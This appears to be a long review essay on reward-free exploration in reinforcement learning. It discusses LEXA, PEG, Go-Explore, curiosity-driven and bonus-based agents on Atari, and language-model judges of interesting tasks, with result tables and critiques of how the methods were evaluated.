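The *cosine distance* compares the current model state with the one inferred from the goal image. Each state is a list of numbers. The agent scales both lists to length 1, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. Two states that point in the same direction score 1, while (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 0.96. Under this measure, scenes that look alike are close together, which suits a robot trying to get its own body into a pose. It works badly in a kitchen, because the robot can nearly match the goal image by putting its arm in the right place without moving the mug.

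The *temporal distance* estimates how many steps separate two images. The agent takes pairs of states from its imagined episodes and trains a network to predict the number of steps between them, divided by the episode's length. The achiever's reward is the negative of this estimate. A robot can move its arm across the scene in a few steps but takes many to pick up a mug and carry it, so the measure gives more weight to the mug's position than to the arm's.

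A network trained only on nearby pairs would not learn what to predict for images that are far apart. For one training pair in ten, Mendonca and colleagues therefore took the two images from different episodes and labelled the pair with the maximum distance. The estimates depend on the current policy, since a less skilled achiever takes longer to reach a goal, and they approach the true shortest times as the policy improves.

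### The test on goal images

Mendonca and colleagues tested LEXA on four sets of goal images:

- **Walker** and **Quadruped** have 12 body poses each, such as lying down or balancing, for a two-legged and a four-legged robot.
- **RoboBins** has 8 goals for a robot arm with two bins and two blocks, from reaching a point to moving both blocks.
- **RoboKitchen** has 12 goals for an arm in a kitchen with a kettle, a light switch, a microwave, cabinets and a burner. Half of them involve two objects.

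These add up to 44, though the paper gives the total as 40 and Mendonca and colleagues write "over 40" on their project page. In the kitchen, the robot succeeded only if every object was in the right place at the end of the episode, including those it was supposed to leave alone.

Mendonca and colleagues compared LEXA with four earlier methods. DDL (Dynamic Distance Learning) also learns a temporal distance but has no separate explorer. GCSL (Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning) copies actions that previously led to a goal, and DIAYN learns a set of distinguishable skills. They gave GCSL and DIAYN LEXA's explorer, since GCSL learned nothing without it, and ran Skew-Fit in its original form. The table gives the percentage of test goals each method achieved at the end of training, averaged over three runs.

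| Domain | LEXA, temporal distance | LEXA, cosine distance | DDL | DIAYN | GCSL | Skew-Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboKitchen | 37.50 | 6.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| RoboBins | 69.44 | 45.83 | 35.42 | 13.69 | 7.94 | 15.77 |
| Quadruped | 31.39 | 56.11 | 22.50 | 13.81 | 15.83 | 5.52 |
| Walker | 36.72 | 73.06 | 40.00 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.01 |

LEXA was the only method to make progress in the kitchen. With the temporal distance, it did so on four of the six single-object tasks and could sometimes both move a kettle and open a cabinet to match a single goal image. Good exploration wasn't enough on its own, since DIAYN and GCSL used LEXA's explorer and still failed to learn skills from what it found.

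The better distance depends on the domain, as Mendonca and colleagues had expected. Cosine does better when the robot's body is the only thing in the scene, and temporal does better when there are objects to move. Over the four domains, the temporal distance averages 44% and cosine 45%, but picking the better one for each domain gives 59%. To get that gain, an owner would have to know what kind of request was coming, or the robot would have to train with both. When Mendonca and colleagues trained one agent across several environments, it made progress in all of them with the temporal distance but made none in the kitchen with cosine.

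The gap between LEXA and Skew-Fit probably overstates the weakness of Skew-Fit's method for choosing goals, because the original Skew-Fit has no world model. Hu, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning Goals for Exploration*, later ran Skew-Fit's original code on three harder tasks, where it never succeeded. When they rebuilt its method for choosing goals on top of LEXA's world model, it achieved some of the goals. On Skew-Fit's own benchmark, which has simpler goals, LEXA left a pushed object 2.3 cm from its target on average, compared with 4.9 cm for Skew-Fit, and a picked-up object 1.4 cm away, compared with 1.8 cm.

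Mendonca and colleagues then removed parts of LEXA and repeated the RoboBins test. Without the separate explorer, the agent explored only by aiming at images it had already stored, and it did not discover the more interesting tasks. During training, LEXA's explorer also came across the harder multi-object arrangements much more often than Skew-Fit did. So LEXA found new situations by seeking uncertain states, then turned them into skills by practising goals it set itself.

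### Outside rewards as goal images

The test that came closest to using an outside reward covered seven of the control tasks from the Plan2Explore study. LEXA cannot take a reward function as input, so Mendonca and colleagues made goal images to match the rewards, such as a picture of the walker standing up. They compared LEXA with Plan2Explore, which received the reward function after exploring, and with DrQ-v2, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent that received the reward throughout training.

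| Task | DrQ-v2 | LEXA | Plan2Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher Hard | 970 | 937 | 66 |
| Walker Stand | 968 | 957 | 331 |
| Cartpole Balance Sparse | 983 | 996 | 860 |
| Cup Catch | 909 | 969 | 962 |
| Hopper Stand | 957 | 840 | 841 |
| Pendulum Swing-up | 837 | 788 | 792 |
| Cartpole Balance | 989 | 886 | 950 |

LEXA averages 910 over the seven tasks, close to DrQ-v2's 945 and far above Plan2Explore's 686. But nearly all of its lead over Plan2Explore comes from Walker Stand and Reacher Hard. On the other five tasks, LEXA averages 896 and Plan2Explore 881. Some of the tasks are also easy. In the experiments of Sekar and colleagues, an agent that had only made random movements scored 963 on Cartpole Balance, more than either LEXA or Plan2Explore.

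A goal image may have helped LEXA on Reacher Hard, where an arm has to touch a small target. LEXA received a picture of the arm already on the target, while Plan2Explore had to learn what earns reward from its own recordings, few of which would have shown the arm there. Mendonca and colleagues call their set-up "arguably harder" for LEXA because it is never given the reward, but someone who knew the reward had already worked out what success looks like.

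The LEXA scores come from a single run, and Mendonca and colleagues warn against using them for rigorous comparisons. They also used early stopping, which means keeping the agent from some point before the end of training, but the paper does not give the rule for choosing that point. If they chose it by the score on the test task, the outside reward affected the result and probably inflated it. For example, if an agent's true score is 850 and its measured score varies between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 50, the best of ten checkpoints will average about 927. The Plan2Explore scores come from the last 20 episodes before a fixed step, so they are not inflated this way. The larger table of goal images also avoids this problem because it reports success at the end of training, which makes it better evidence for LEXA than the comparison with DrQ-v2.

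### Rewards that an image cannot express

All seven tasks amount to reaching a position and holding it. Plan2Explore's list has 13 more tasks, seven of which reward continued movement: walking and running on two legs, walking and running on four, running as a cheetah, hopping as a hopper, and keeping an object spinning with a finger.

A still image doesn't show speed. The state of a simulated body in *DeepMind Control Suite* consists of position-like and velocity-like variables, and a single frame contains only the positions. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) lists the walker's rewards. Standing requires an upright torso at a minimum height, running includes a component for forward speed, and flipping includes one for angular momentum. Given a picture of the walker in mid-stride, LEXA's achiever could match it perfectly by freezing in that pose, but this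 would earn little of the reward for running. The temporal distance makes this worse, because Mendonca and colleagues deliberately compute it from single-image codes and remove the model's memory of earlier frames.

Images also can't show the order of events or what the robot should do or avoid along the way. Turning off the hob before moving the pan ends in the same picture as turning it off afterwards, and images can't specify the quiet tidying for the same reason.

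However, an image specifies details that nobody cares about. Many arrangements of a kitchen count as tidy, but the owner has to choose one and find a way to produce a picture of it. The extra detail did no harm in the standing task, where any upright pose earns the reward. Mendonca and colleagues list easier ways to specify goals, such as natural language, among the problems left to solve.

Plan2Explore doesn't have these limits, because it can train a policy for any reward it can calculate from its recordings. On the seven movement tasks that LEXA's test left out, it averaged 517, compared with 658 for Dreamer. However, Plan2Explore needs a reward function and a new round of training for each request, whereas LEXA can act immediately, but only on requests that a picture can show.

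### Planning which goal to practise

LEXA spends half of its real episodes aiming at images drawn at random from memory. Hu and colleagues compared it with a version that used only the explorer in the real environment and trained its achiever entirely in imagination. LEXA did worse, so they concluded that random goals from memory improve neither exploration nor training.

Their alternative, Planning Exploratory Goals (PEG), keeps LEXA's world model and both policies but changes how the agent chooses goals and uses its episodes. Each episode now has two halves, a structure borrowed from the game-playing agent Go-Explore. The achiever first heads for a goal, and the explorer takes over wherever it ends up. PEG picks the goal g that maximises

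E[V(s_T)]

where s_T is the state in which the achiever ends up after T steps when it is given g, and V is the total disagreement reward, discounted over time, that the explorer can expect from there.

Suppose the household robot can reliably reach the drawer handle but fumbles when reaching for the cupboard. A rule that prefers rare states would choose the inside of the cupboard, the rarest state the robot could aim for. But if the robot's world model predicts that its arm will stall above the table, where there is little left to learn, PEG might give that goal a value of 0.2. It might give the drawer handle a value of 0.9, because aiming there puts the arm next to an unopened drawer, so PEG would choose the handle.

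To find a good goal, PEG draws 2,000 candidates from the whole state space, runs the achiever towards each one in the world model, and scores where it ends up. It then draws new candidates near the better ones, and does this for five rounds. The candidates don't have to be states the agent has seen, or even ones it could reach. In a maze with a simulated four-legged ant, PEG sometimes chose points inside a wall early in training, which can be useful if heading for them takes the agent somewhere interesting.

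Hu and colleagues tested PEG on four problems: a point moving through a maze, the walker travelling to distant positions, the ant in its maze, and a robot arm stacking three blocks. They ran each method ten times, and all of them used LEXA's world model. PEG did best on all four problems, with a larger lead on the harder ones. It stacked the blocks about 30% of the time, while every other method stayed close to zero. Halfway through training, the ant using PEG had visited about 68,000 states in the farthest part of the maze, compared with about 3,000 using MEGA, a method that aims at the rarest states in memory.

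Both halves of the episode mattered. The ant never succeeded when Hu and colleagues removed the exploring half, and it did poorly when they replaced the trained explorer with random movements. It also did worse when they chose goals at random, or by PEG's own score but only from states in memory. Exploring from a well-chosen starting point therefore worked better than always exploring from the beginning. The choice of starting point matters, because exploring with no goals sometimes beat MEGA and Skew-Fit on the walker.

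PEG's tests differ from LEXA's in ways that limit the comparison. PEG's agents received exact positions and joint angles instead of camera images, and they succeeded if they came close enough to the goal at any time, whereas LEXA had to be there at the end. Hu and colleagues also picked test goals that need a lot of exploration, which favours a method built to explore. They used trial runs to tune one of PEG's settings separately for each environment, so some outside feedback may have helped here too. The ant's goals included joint velocities, which a photograph can't show, but the test checked only the ant's position.

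The block-stacking agent also became slightly worse at picking up one block and stacking two around the time it began to stack three. Hu and colleagues suggest that a policy network of fixed size may struggle to hold a growing set of skills. They doubt that exploration with no information about later tasks can succeed in a reasonable time when the space of goals is extremely large.

### Work since PEG

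*Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) supplies some of that information. Its agent, Cago, uses the same two-part episodes and a Dreamer world model, but takes its goals from demonstrations, matched to what it can currently do. This drops the condition that nobody tells the agent what is worth reaching. *BeJEPA* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a world model for a humanoid robot without task rewards and lets people set the robot's position, heading and whole-body posture. A picture could still largely express these goals.

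Other researchers have moved away from target states. The agent in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) practises on goals it sets itself to prepare for unfamiliar tasks in which it gets no description of the goal. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) also uses the agent's uncertainty to guide exploration, but tests the agent on rewards for walking, running and hopping as well as for reaching a point in a maze.

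The disagreement reward did fairly well in a later comparison. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 intrinsic rewards in the same agent, a newer version of Dreamer. On 25 control tasks with joint readings as input, disagreement was among the best, and many of the rewards led to zero-shot scores as high as those of agents trained on the task itself. Disagreement also did better on average than two more elaborate rewards that use ensembles to estimate information gain.

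Results were much weaker in Craftax, a game in which the player gathers materials and uses them to make tools. The best exploring agent reached only 51% of the score of an agent trained on the game's reward, and simple prediction error did particularly well there. Keller and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the way many achievements in the game depend on earlier ones. Increasing the agent's practice on a new task in its frozen world model from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved its zero-shot score, but the agent then adapted less well when it began to play the real game. Keller and colleagues suggest that the model may predict familiar situations accurately and the next stages of the game badly, so that extra practice commits the policy to what it has already learned. This is a risk for any agent that, like LEXA, learns mostly in imagination.

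*AnyGoal* (2026), a benchmark for world models, points to a related weakness. It tests whether a model can predict what happens when a new goal calls for familiar states and actions in new combinations, which proved difficult for a diverse set of models. The household robot might have opened the drawer many times and carried the mug many times, but its model could still mispredict what happens when it opens the drawer with the mug in its gripper. *AnyGoal* argues that no agent can realistically experience every combination, and that a model instead needs enough experience of each underlying mechanism, along with training that makes it learn how actions cause changes.

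## Why do exploring agents score well in video games, and how far do they rely on the score?

Video games let researchers test exploring agents on a reward someone else designed, because nearly every game keeps a score. Most of this work uses a benchmark of several dozen games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. Some of these games give points every few seconds, while others give none until the player has completed a long series of correct actions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to cross room after room of traps. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) describes it as perhaps the hardest game in the set.

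An agent can therefore score highly in such a game by exploring well, but the score may also have guided its exploration. Go-Explore, from which PEG borrowed its two-part episodes, uses the score at several points in its training. Other agents learn from curiosity alone, without access to the score.

### Detachment and derailment

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) traces the failures of earlier exploring agents to two problems. One is *detachment*, in which an agent stops returning to a promising place. Suppose the household robot finds a cupboard at one end of the kitchen and a drawer at the other. It searches half of the cupboard, then happens to spend a week on the drawer. By then its network has forgotten how to open the cupboard, and its earlier visits have used up the novelty reward that led it there, so nothing draws it back. Letting the reward grow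 again over time doesn't solve this, because the agent can forget again.

*Derailment* happens when an agent's exploration stops it from getting back to a place it has already reached. Many agents explore by mixing random actions into everything they do. Suppose the back of the cupboard is 100 correct actions away and any random action spoils the attempt. If 5% of the robot's actions are random, it gets there in about 0.6% of attempts. If 1% are random, it gets there in about 37%, but it will hardly explore once it arrives because so few of its actions are random.

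### Return first, then explore

Go-Explore separates the journey from the exploring. It keeps an *archive* of the places it has visited, and because a game has too many states to store one by one, it groups similar states into *cells*. The basic version shrinks each frame of the game into a small, coarse greyscale picture, and frames that produce the same picture belong to the same cell. The agent then repeats four steps:

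1. It picks a cell from the archive, favouring cells it has seen less often.
2. It goes back to that cell by reloading a saved state of the simulator, much as a player reloads a saved game.
3. It explores from there with 100 random actions, repeating its previous action 95% of the time so that it keeps moving in one direction for a while.
4. It adds each new cell to the archive, along with the actions that led there. If it has found a better route to a cell it already knows, meaning one that earns more points or is shorter, it replaces the old route.

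The chance of picking a cell is proportional to

W = 1 / √(C_seen + 1)

where C_seen is the number of exploring steps in which the agent has visited the cell. If the household robot has visited the cupboard 3 times and the table 99 times, the weights are 0.5 and 0.1, so it returns to the cupboard five times as often. Nothing in this formula depends on the game's score.

The right level of detail for the pictures varies between games and even within one game. If the pictures are too detailed, almost every frame becomes its own cell. If they are too coarse, different rooms look the same and the agent stops finding anything new. Go-Explore therefore keeps retuning the picture size and the number of grey levels, without using the game score, to maximise H/L on a sample of recent frames. H measures how evenly the frames spread over the cells and equals 1 when the spread is perfectly even. L is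 √(|n/T − 1| + 1), where n is the number of cells and T is the target number. A setting that produces four times the target number of cells has L = 2, which halves H/L.

### From a lucky route to a reliable policy

The archive contains sequences of actions that worked once, in a game that runs identically every time. They would soon fail in the standard test, where a quarter of the time the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore add a *robustification phase*, in which a network learns from the recorded routes. The network starts near the end of a route and practises until it scores at least as much as the recording did from that point. Each time it succeeds, its starting point moves back a little towards the beginning of the game. Each network learns from ten routes, each from a separate exploration run.

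Ecoffet and colleagues did this for 11 games that researchers considered hard to explore or in which the best earlier agents scored below the average human.

| Game | Average human | Best earlier agent | Go-Explore after robustification | Go-Explore's best score while exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 11,618 | 43,791 | 24,758 |
| Pitfall | 6,463 | 0 | 6,954 | 6,945 |
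| Private Eye | 69,571 | 26,364 | 95,756 | 60,529 |
| Gravitar | 3,351 | 3,906 | 7,588 | 13,385 |
| Venture | 1,187 | 1,916 | 2,281 | 3,074 |
| Solaris | 12,326 | 3,282 | 19,671 | 20,306 |
| Freeway | 30 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Skiing | −4,336 | −10,386 | −3,660 | −4,242 |
| Bowling | 160 | 69 | 260 | 247 |
| Berzerk | 2,630 | 1,383 | 197,376 | 131,216 |
| Centipede | 12,017 | 10,166 | 1,422,628 | 613,815 |

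After robustification, Go-Explore beat the average human in all 11 games. It also beat the best earlier agent in ten of them and tied it at the maximum score in Freeway. In Pitfall, it beat the average human by only about 8%, but no earlier agent had scored any points under the same test conditions. Agent57 passed human level on the whole benchmark at about the same time, though its tests left out the random repeats. Go-Explore scored higher than Agent57 in seven of the 11 games and used 30 to 40 billion frames per game, compared with Agent57's 100 billion.

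The last column of the table averages the best episode from each exploration run, whereas the other columns report average play, so they are not directly comparable. Ecoffet and colleagues also ran the exploration phase on all 55 games in their set and found at least one route with a superhuman score in each. The agent explored without any random disturbance, usually for 2 billion frames, though it needed more in three of the games. The researchers did not train a reliable policy for the 44 games outside the table, partly because of the cost and partly because earlier agents already played them well.

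### Better cells, and an agent that travels by itself

Ecoffet and colleagues also tried cells that contain only information useful for exploring. In Pitfall, a cell consisted of the room number and the player's position. In Montezuma's Revenge, it also included the player's keys and the level. With these cells, the agent found all 255 rooms of Pitfall, and after robustification it averaged 102,571 points out of a possible 112,000. In Montezuma's Revenge it averaged 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million. The version with shrunken pictures scored about a fifteenth as much in Pitfall and a fortieth as much in Montezuma's Revenge. Much of Go-Explore's success therefore depends on how well its cells fit the game.

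For Montezuma's Revenge, the agent also gave extra weight, when picking cells, to the cell with the most keys at each location, and it cut a cell's weight by a factor of ten for every level below the highest one reached. Keys and levels aren't points, but somebody who knew the game chose them as signs of progress.

Another version of Go-Explore uses a goal-conditioned policy to travel to the chosen cell instead of reloading a saved state. This version comes closest to being autotelic, because the agent chooses a goal, pursues it and rewards itself for getting there. Such policies struggle with distant goals, so the agent follows its recorded route one cell at a time, earning a reward of 1 for each intermediate goal and 3 for the last. It then explores either by taking random actions or by setting itself more goals, some of which are neighbouring cells it has never visited.

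This version averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall, using the hand-designed cells. Those scores are far below the agent's scores with the same kind of cells and saved states, although they were still rising when training ended. The agent also found more than four times as many new cells by setting goals as by taking random actions. The two methods did equally well at the start of training, and the gap grew as the policy improved, which is good evidence that skills an agent gains from its own goals help it explore.

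Travelling back each time also weeds out routes that depend on luck. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a busy highway with an overpass. If the robot can save its progress after every gap in the traffic, it will eventually piece together a lucky crossing that no policy could repeat reliably. If it has to start again each time, it will probably learn to use the overpass.

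### The robot and the four shelves

Ecoffet and colleagues also tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that must put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. The arm gets a reward only when the object is on the target shelf. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent trained for a billion frames without ever earning the reward. Go-Explore found a way to put the object on each shelf within 20 million frames of exploring, and robustification then produced a reliable policy in 198 of 200 runs.

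A comparison agent received a *count-based* intrinsic reward of 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has entered a cell. It used the same cells as Go-Explore and trained for 2 billion frames, but it never earned the outside reward and found only a fraction of the cells. In each of 20 runs, the arm learned to touch the object and gripped it at least once. But in 18 of them, it gripped the object no more than a tenth as often as it touched it, even though gripping earned a higher intrinsic reward.

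Ecoffet and colleagues attribute this to derailment, since the arm had discovered the grip but couldn't repeat it. That seems right, but Go-Explore never had to repeat the grip while exploring, because it could reload the simulation from just after the fingers closed. A real arm can't do that, so it would face the same difficulty as the count-based agent.

### Where the score enters

Go-Explore chooses which cell to revisit without looking at points, at least in its basic version. But the score, or information that stands in for it, enters at these stages:

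- **Keeping routes.** When the agent knows two routes to the same cell, it keeps the one with the higher score.
- **Choosing recordings.** The Atari network learns from the shortest of the highest-scoring complete episodes in each run.
- **Robustification.** This is ordinary reinforcement learning on the game's reward, usually for 10 billion frames. Ecoffet and colleagues also choose the final network by its score, but they retest it on 1,000 new episodes, which avoids the problem with early stopping in the LEXA comparison.
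- **The travelling version.** The agent adds the game's reward, limited to between −2 and 2, to its own reward for reaching cells. At test time, it heads for the highest-scoring cell in its archive.
- **The robot's cells.** Each cell records the gripper's position, whether it is touching or gripping the object, and whether the object is on the target shelf. For a shelf with a door, it also records the positions of the door and latch.

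Go-Explore uses the game's score while exploring, so it is not reward-free, and the score is not an outside reward for it. It also trains on the score for far longer than a fine-tuning test would allow.

The archive rule probably matters less for finding new rooms than for collecting points on the way, because the agent decides where to go by counting visits. An agent that kept only the shortest routes might reach the same rooms with fewer points. Ecoffet and colleagues don't report a run like that, so we don't know how much the score helped the agent explore.

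The engineers built the desired outcome into the robot's cells before it began to explore, by counting "object on the target shelf" as a new place, and they ran the exploration separately for each shelf. This hint alone did not solve the task, since the count-based agent also had it and failed. But if an owner asked the robot to use a different shelf, the robot would have to explore again unless it had already put an object there by accident.

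### Agents that never see the score

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, removed the score from training altogether. Their agents learn from prediction error, a form of knowledge-based motivation. One network, φ, turns each frame into a short list of numbers, and another, f, predicts the list for the next frame from the current frame x_t and the action a_t. The reward is the squared error:

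r = ‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})‖²

If the agent predicts (0.2, 0.7) and gets (0.5, 0.3), its reward is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. As the agent learns what happens in a place, its errors there shrink and it moves on. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere. Two other choices for φ worked much better: a fixed network with random weights, and a network that learns to infer which action the agent took between two frames, so its features describe things the agent can affect.

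Burda and colleagues also hid the signal that marks the end of an episode, because it can reveal information about the score. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, an agent that gets a reward of 1 for every moment it stays alive achieves a high score. Without the signal, the end of a game only returns an exploring agent to the start, which it finds predictable and tends to avoid.

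The agents with learned features scored higher than random play in 75% of 48 Atari games, and those with random features did so in 70%. Burda and colleagues also report slightly lower figures, 71% and 67%, for most of the training period. If curiosity were unrelated to the score, one might expect an agent to beat random play in about half of the games. The chance of it doing so in at least 36 of the 48 games (75%) would then be less than 0.1%, and in at least 32 (67%) about 1.5%. So the link between curiosity and score looks real, though random play is a weak baseline.

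*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) reported progress in the first level of Super Mario Bros. from curiosity alone. Burda and colleagues later ran 2,048 copies of the game in parallel, and their agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. An agent that had explored one level also adapted faster to the next than an agent starting from scratch. On a level with a different colour scheme, only the learned features helped. The reward in these transfer tests was still curiosity, so they don't show how the agent would respond to a new outside reward.

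Burda and colleagues found that curious agents did worse than random play in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey. In Pong, episodes kept getting longer while the score levelled off, because the agent had learned to keep the ball bouncing instead of winning points.

### The noisy TV

A well-known weakness of using prediction error as a reward is that the reward never fades when an outcome is random, because the agent can never learn to predict it. Suppose the household robot flips a coin and records heads as 1 and tails as 0. Its best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every flip. Its errors with the cup fall towards zero with practice, so it will eventually prefer the coin.

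Researchers call this the *noisy TV problem*, after a thought experiment about an agent that can't stop watching a television that changes channels at random. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces it to 1991, when Schmidhuber, an early researcher on artificial curiosity, proposed rewarding the fall in prediction error (learning progress) instead of the error itself. The ensemble disagreement used by Plan2Explore and LEXA also fades when outcomes are random.

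Burda and colleagues never saw the problem in their games, so they built a maze to show it. The agent had to cross nine rooms, with an outside reward only at the goal. An agent with that reward alone never found the goal, but with curiosity added, it usually learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal eventually. The learned features can filter out changes that have nothing to do with the agent's actions, but they didn't prevent the slowdown because the agent itself was changing the channel.

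*Random network distillation*, which Burda and others proposed soon afterwards, avoids predicting what happens next. It uses a fixed network f with random weights and trains a second network f̂ to copy its output for the current state s:

r = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

The copy is accurate for states like those the agent has often seen and poor for unfamiliar ones, so the reward measures novelty. The robot soon stops getting much reward from the coin once it has seen both sides a few times, because it no longer has to guess which will come up. A television that kept showing new pictures could still reward it, because each picture would be unfamiliar.

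### Curiosity on top of the score

Most agents in this line of research combine an intrinsic reward with the game's own score:

r = r_ext + β · r_int

where r_ext is the score, r_int is the intrinsic reward, or *bonus*, and β sets how much the bonus counts. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested whether bonuses help when everything else stays the same. They gave four bonuses to the same strong agent, called Rainbow: prediction error, random network distillation and two *pseudo-counts*, which estimate how often the agent has seen a state like the current one and pay more for rarer states. They compared these with *ε-greedy* exploration, where the agent simply takes a random action some small fraction of the time.

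In Montezuma's Revenge, pseudo-counts and random network distillation both averaged close to 5,000 points after 200 million frames, far more than ε-greedy, while prediction error did only a little better than ε-greedy. None of these exploration bonuses visibly beat ε-greedy in the six other games that researchers class as hard to explore because points are rare, and ε-greedy was clearly better in one of them, Gravitar. Across all 60 games, the bonuses raised scores in a few and lowered them by roughly as much in others.

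Taïga and colleagues then tested two possible explanations for the bonuses' weak results. Because researchers usually tune bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, the team retuned two of them on five easier games, which made little difference outside those five. They also extended training to a billion frames, but this didn't help in the hard games, apart from a gain for random network distillation in Montezuma's Revenge. Only Noisy Networks, which adds noise to the agent's weights and uses no bonus, improved on ε-greedy across the whole set of games. They conclude that some of the progress credited to bonuses came from better agents and longer training. For example, the original results for random network distillation used 1.97 billion frames, compared with 100 million for the older pseudo-count method.

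Burda and colleagues had found some benefit in their own small test, where adding curiosity raised the score in four of five games with rare rewards. But they ran each setting only three times, and they say in their appendix that they saw no large difference.

More recent comparisons haven't produced a clear winner either. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a new bonus on six Atari games. Random network distillation performs about as well as the new bonus in Breakout, Pong and Qbert, and slightly better in Pitfall. In Gravitar, it starts well ahead of every other method but then drops to the new bonus's level. Outside Atari, Keller and colleagues found that simple prediction error did particularly well in Craftax, so the method's known flaw doesn't always matter in practice.

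### Do game designers line up novelty and score?

Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity earns points because of how people design games. A good designer keeps leading the player to something new and gives points along the way, so an agent that seeks out new things collects points as a by-product. Each brick the agent destroys in Breakout adds points and makes the pattern of remaining bricks less familiar. In Mario, the agent has to get further through the level to see anything new.

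This would also explain why the bonuses added so little in easy games in Taïga and colleagues' experiments. If the score and novelty reward the same behavior, an agent that already learns from the score gains little from a novelty bonus. But this doesn't explain the results in hard games, where points are rare and the bonus ought to guide the agent between them. Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may already provide some of the bonus's benefit, because it replays rare and important experiences more often.

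A low score can mean that new things earn no points in a game, or that the agent never found them. In Pitfall, finding new places may well earn points if the agent explores thoroughly enough. None of the bonuses earned any points there in the first 50 million frames, but Go-Explore found routes worth thousands of points by returning to places it had rarely visited.

A simpler explanation may also account for many of the results. In most games, losing stops the player from earning points and sends them back to the start, which a curious agent has seen many times. Curiosity and the score therefore both reward staying alive, even if the designer never planned a path of discoveries. This explains the Breakout result at least as well as planned discoveries do, since a reward for survival alone produces a high score. It partly explains the Pong result, where the curious agent learned to avoid losing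 the ball but didn't learn to win.

Burda and colleagues also tested environments that nobody designed as games for people. A simulated four-legged ant learned something like walking, and a robot paddle learned to hit two balls more often. They had no score for the ant, because the standard reward measures distance along a track and a curious ant can walk in any direction. For the paddle, they counted bounces as a measure of interaction. These results show that curiosity leads agents to interact with things, but not that it earns a reward someone else chose.

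A better test would keep a game the same and change what earns points. If curious agents did well only under the designer's original score, the design explanation would look strong. Neither Burda and colleagues nor Taïga and colleagues ran this experiment. Craftax is a partial counterexample, because exploring agents did much worse than an agent trained on the score even though the game was built around discoveries.

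Atari results probably make exploration without reward look more useful than it would be in a home. Game designers often arrange for new discoveries to bring the player closer to the goal, whereas exploring a kitchen may not help a robot put a mug in the sink. A robot that sought prediction errors might keep watching the washing machine because the movement of the clothes is hard to predict.

### Choosing where to return

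Later versions of Go-Explore mostly change how the agent decides what is worth returning to. Ecoffet and colleagues had suggested that an agent could learn its own cells or do without fixed cells. Latent Go-Explore, which Gallouédec and Dellandréa proposed in 2022, replaces the cells with a learned representation of the state, so engineers no longer have to decide what counts as a different place.

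*TopoExplore* (2026) keeps everything in Go-Explore except the formula for choosing a cell, to which it adds one term based on homology, the mathematics of holes in shapes. Because the archive, the return and the exploring stay the same, any difference in results comes from that term. It starts from the formula in the first version of Go-Explore, from 2019, which is more elaborate than the one Ecoffet and colleagues used later:

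Score(c) = M(c) · [ Σₐ ( wₐ · (1/(v(c,a) + ε₁))^pₐ + ε₂ ) + Σₙ wₙ · (1 − HasNeighbor(c,n)) + 1 ]

Here v(c,a) is one of three counts for cell c: how often the agent has chosen it, how often the agent has seen it, and how often the agent has chosen it since it last led to something new. The second sum raises a cell's score if the agent hasn't yet visited the cells next to it. HasNeighbor is 1 if the neighbouring cell n is in the archive and 0 otherwise. The weights w, the powers p and the small constants ε are settings. M(c) depends on the level in Montezuma's Revenge and equals 1 in every other game. As in the later formula, the choice of cell doesn't depend on points.

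Counting visits treats every rarely seen cell as equally interesting, which is a poor guide in a kitchen where many of those cells are dull. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024) instead uses a large pretrained model to choose which saved state to return to, which action to take there, and whether a new state is interesting enough to keep. The model receives a short description of the environment and of Go-Explore's overall strategy, along with its own earlier decisions.

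*Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) compares six ways of choosing where to return. Three come from the original approach: picking at random, favouring rarely visited states and using rules written for the game. A fourth imitates earlier routes, and the last two use a language model. The paper criticises Intelligent Go-Explore for leaving "promising" undefined. In its own method, GLoW, the language model judges states against an explicit breakdown of their value.

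Unlike Go-Explore and the curious agents of Burda and colleagues, these language-model agents can draw on what people have written. *Intelligent Go-Explore* describes its model as a stand-in for human judgement about where to explore. Such an agent might head for a locked door because people have written a lot about locked doors, even if opening one has never earned it a point. It can therefore do without the score and still depend heavily on what people consider worthwhile.

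## Does practice on tasks that a language model finds interesting make an agent more capable?

An agent that follows learning progress spends little time on goals it has mastered or can't reach, but it can still get stuck on trivial ones. Once the household robot can put a cup on the shelf, it can learn to put the cup two centimetres further left, and then to put it there with the handle facing the wall. Each variation takes a little practice and so yields some progress, and the robot will never run out of variations. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the similar example of an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware.

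Researchers have proposed many formulas for whether a task is worth learning, such as measures of its novelty. Zhang and colleagues argue that agents tend to satisfy these formulas in trivial ways, for instance by producing many solutions that differ only superficially. They propose having a large language model judge tasks instead, and call a model used this way a *model of interestingness*. People write a lot about what interests and bores them, so a model trained on their writing may be able to judge which tasks they would consider new and worth learning.

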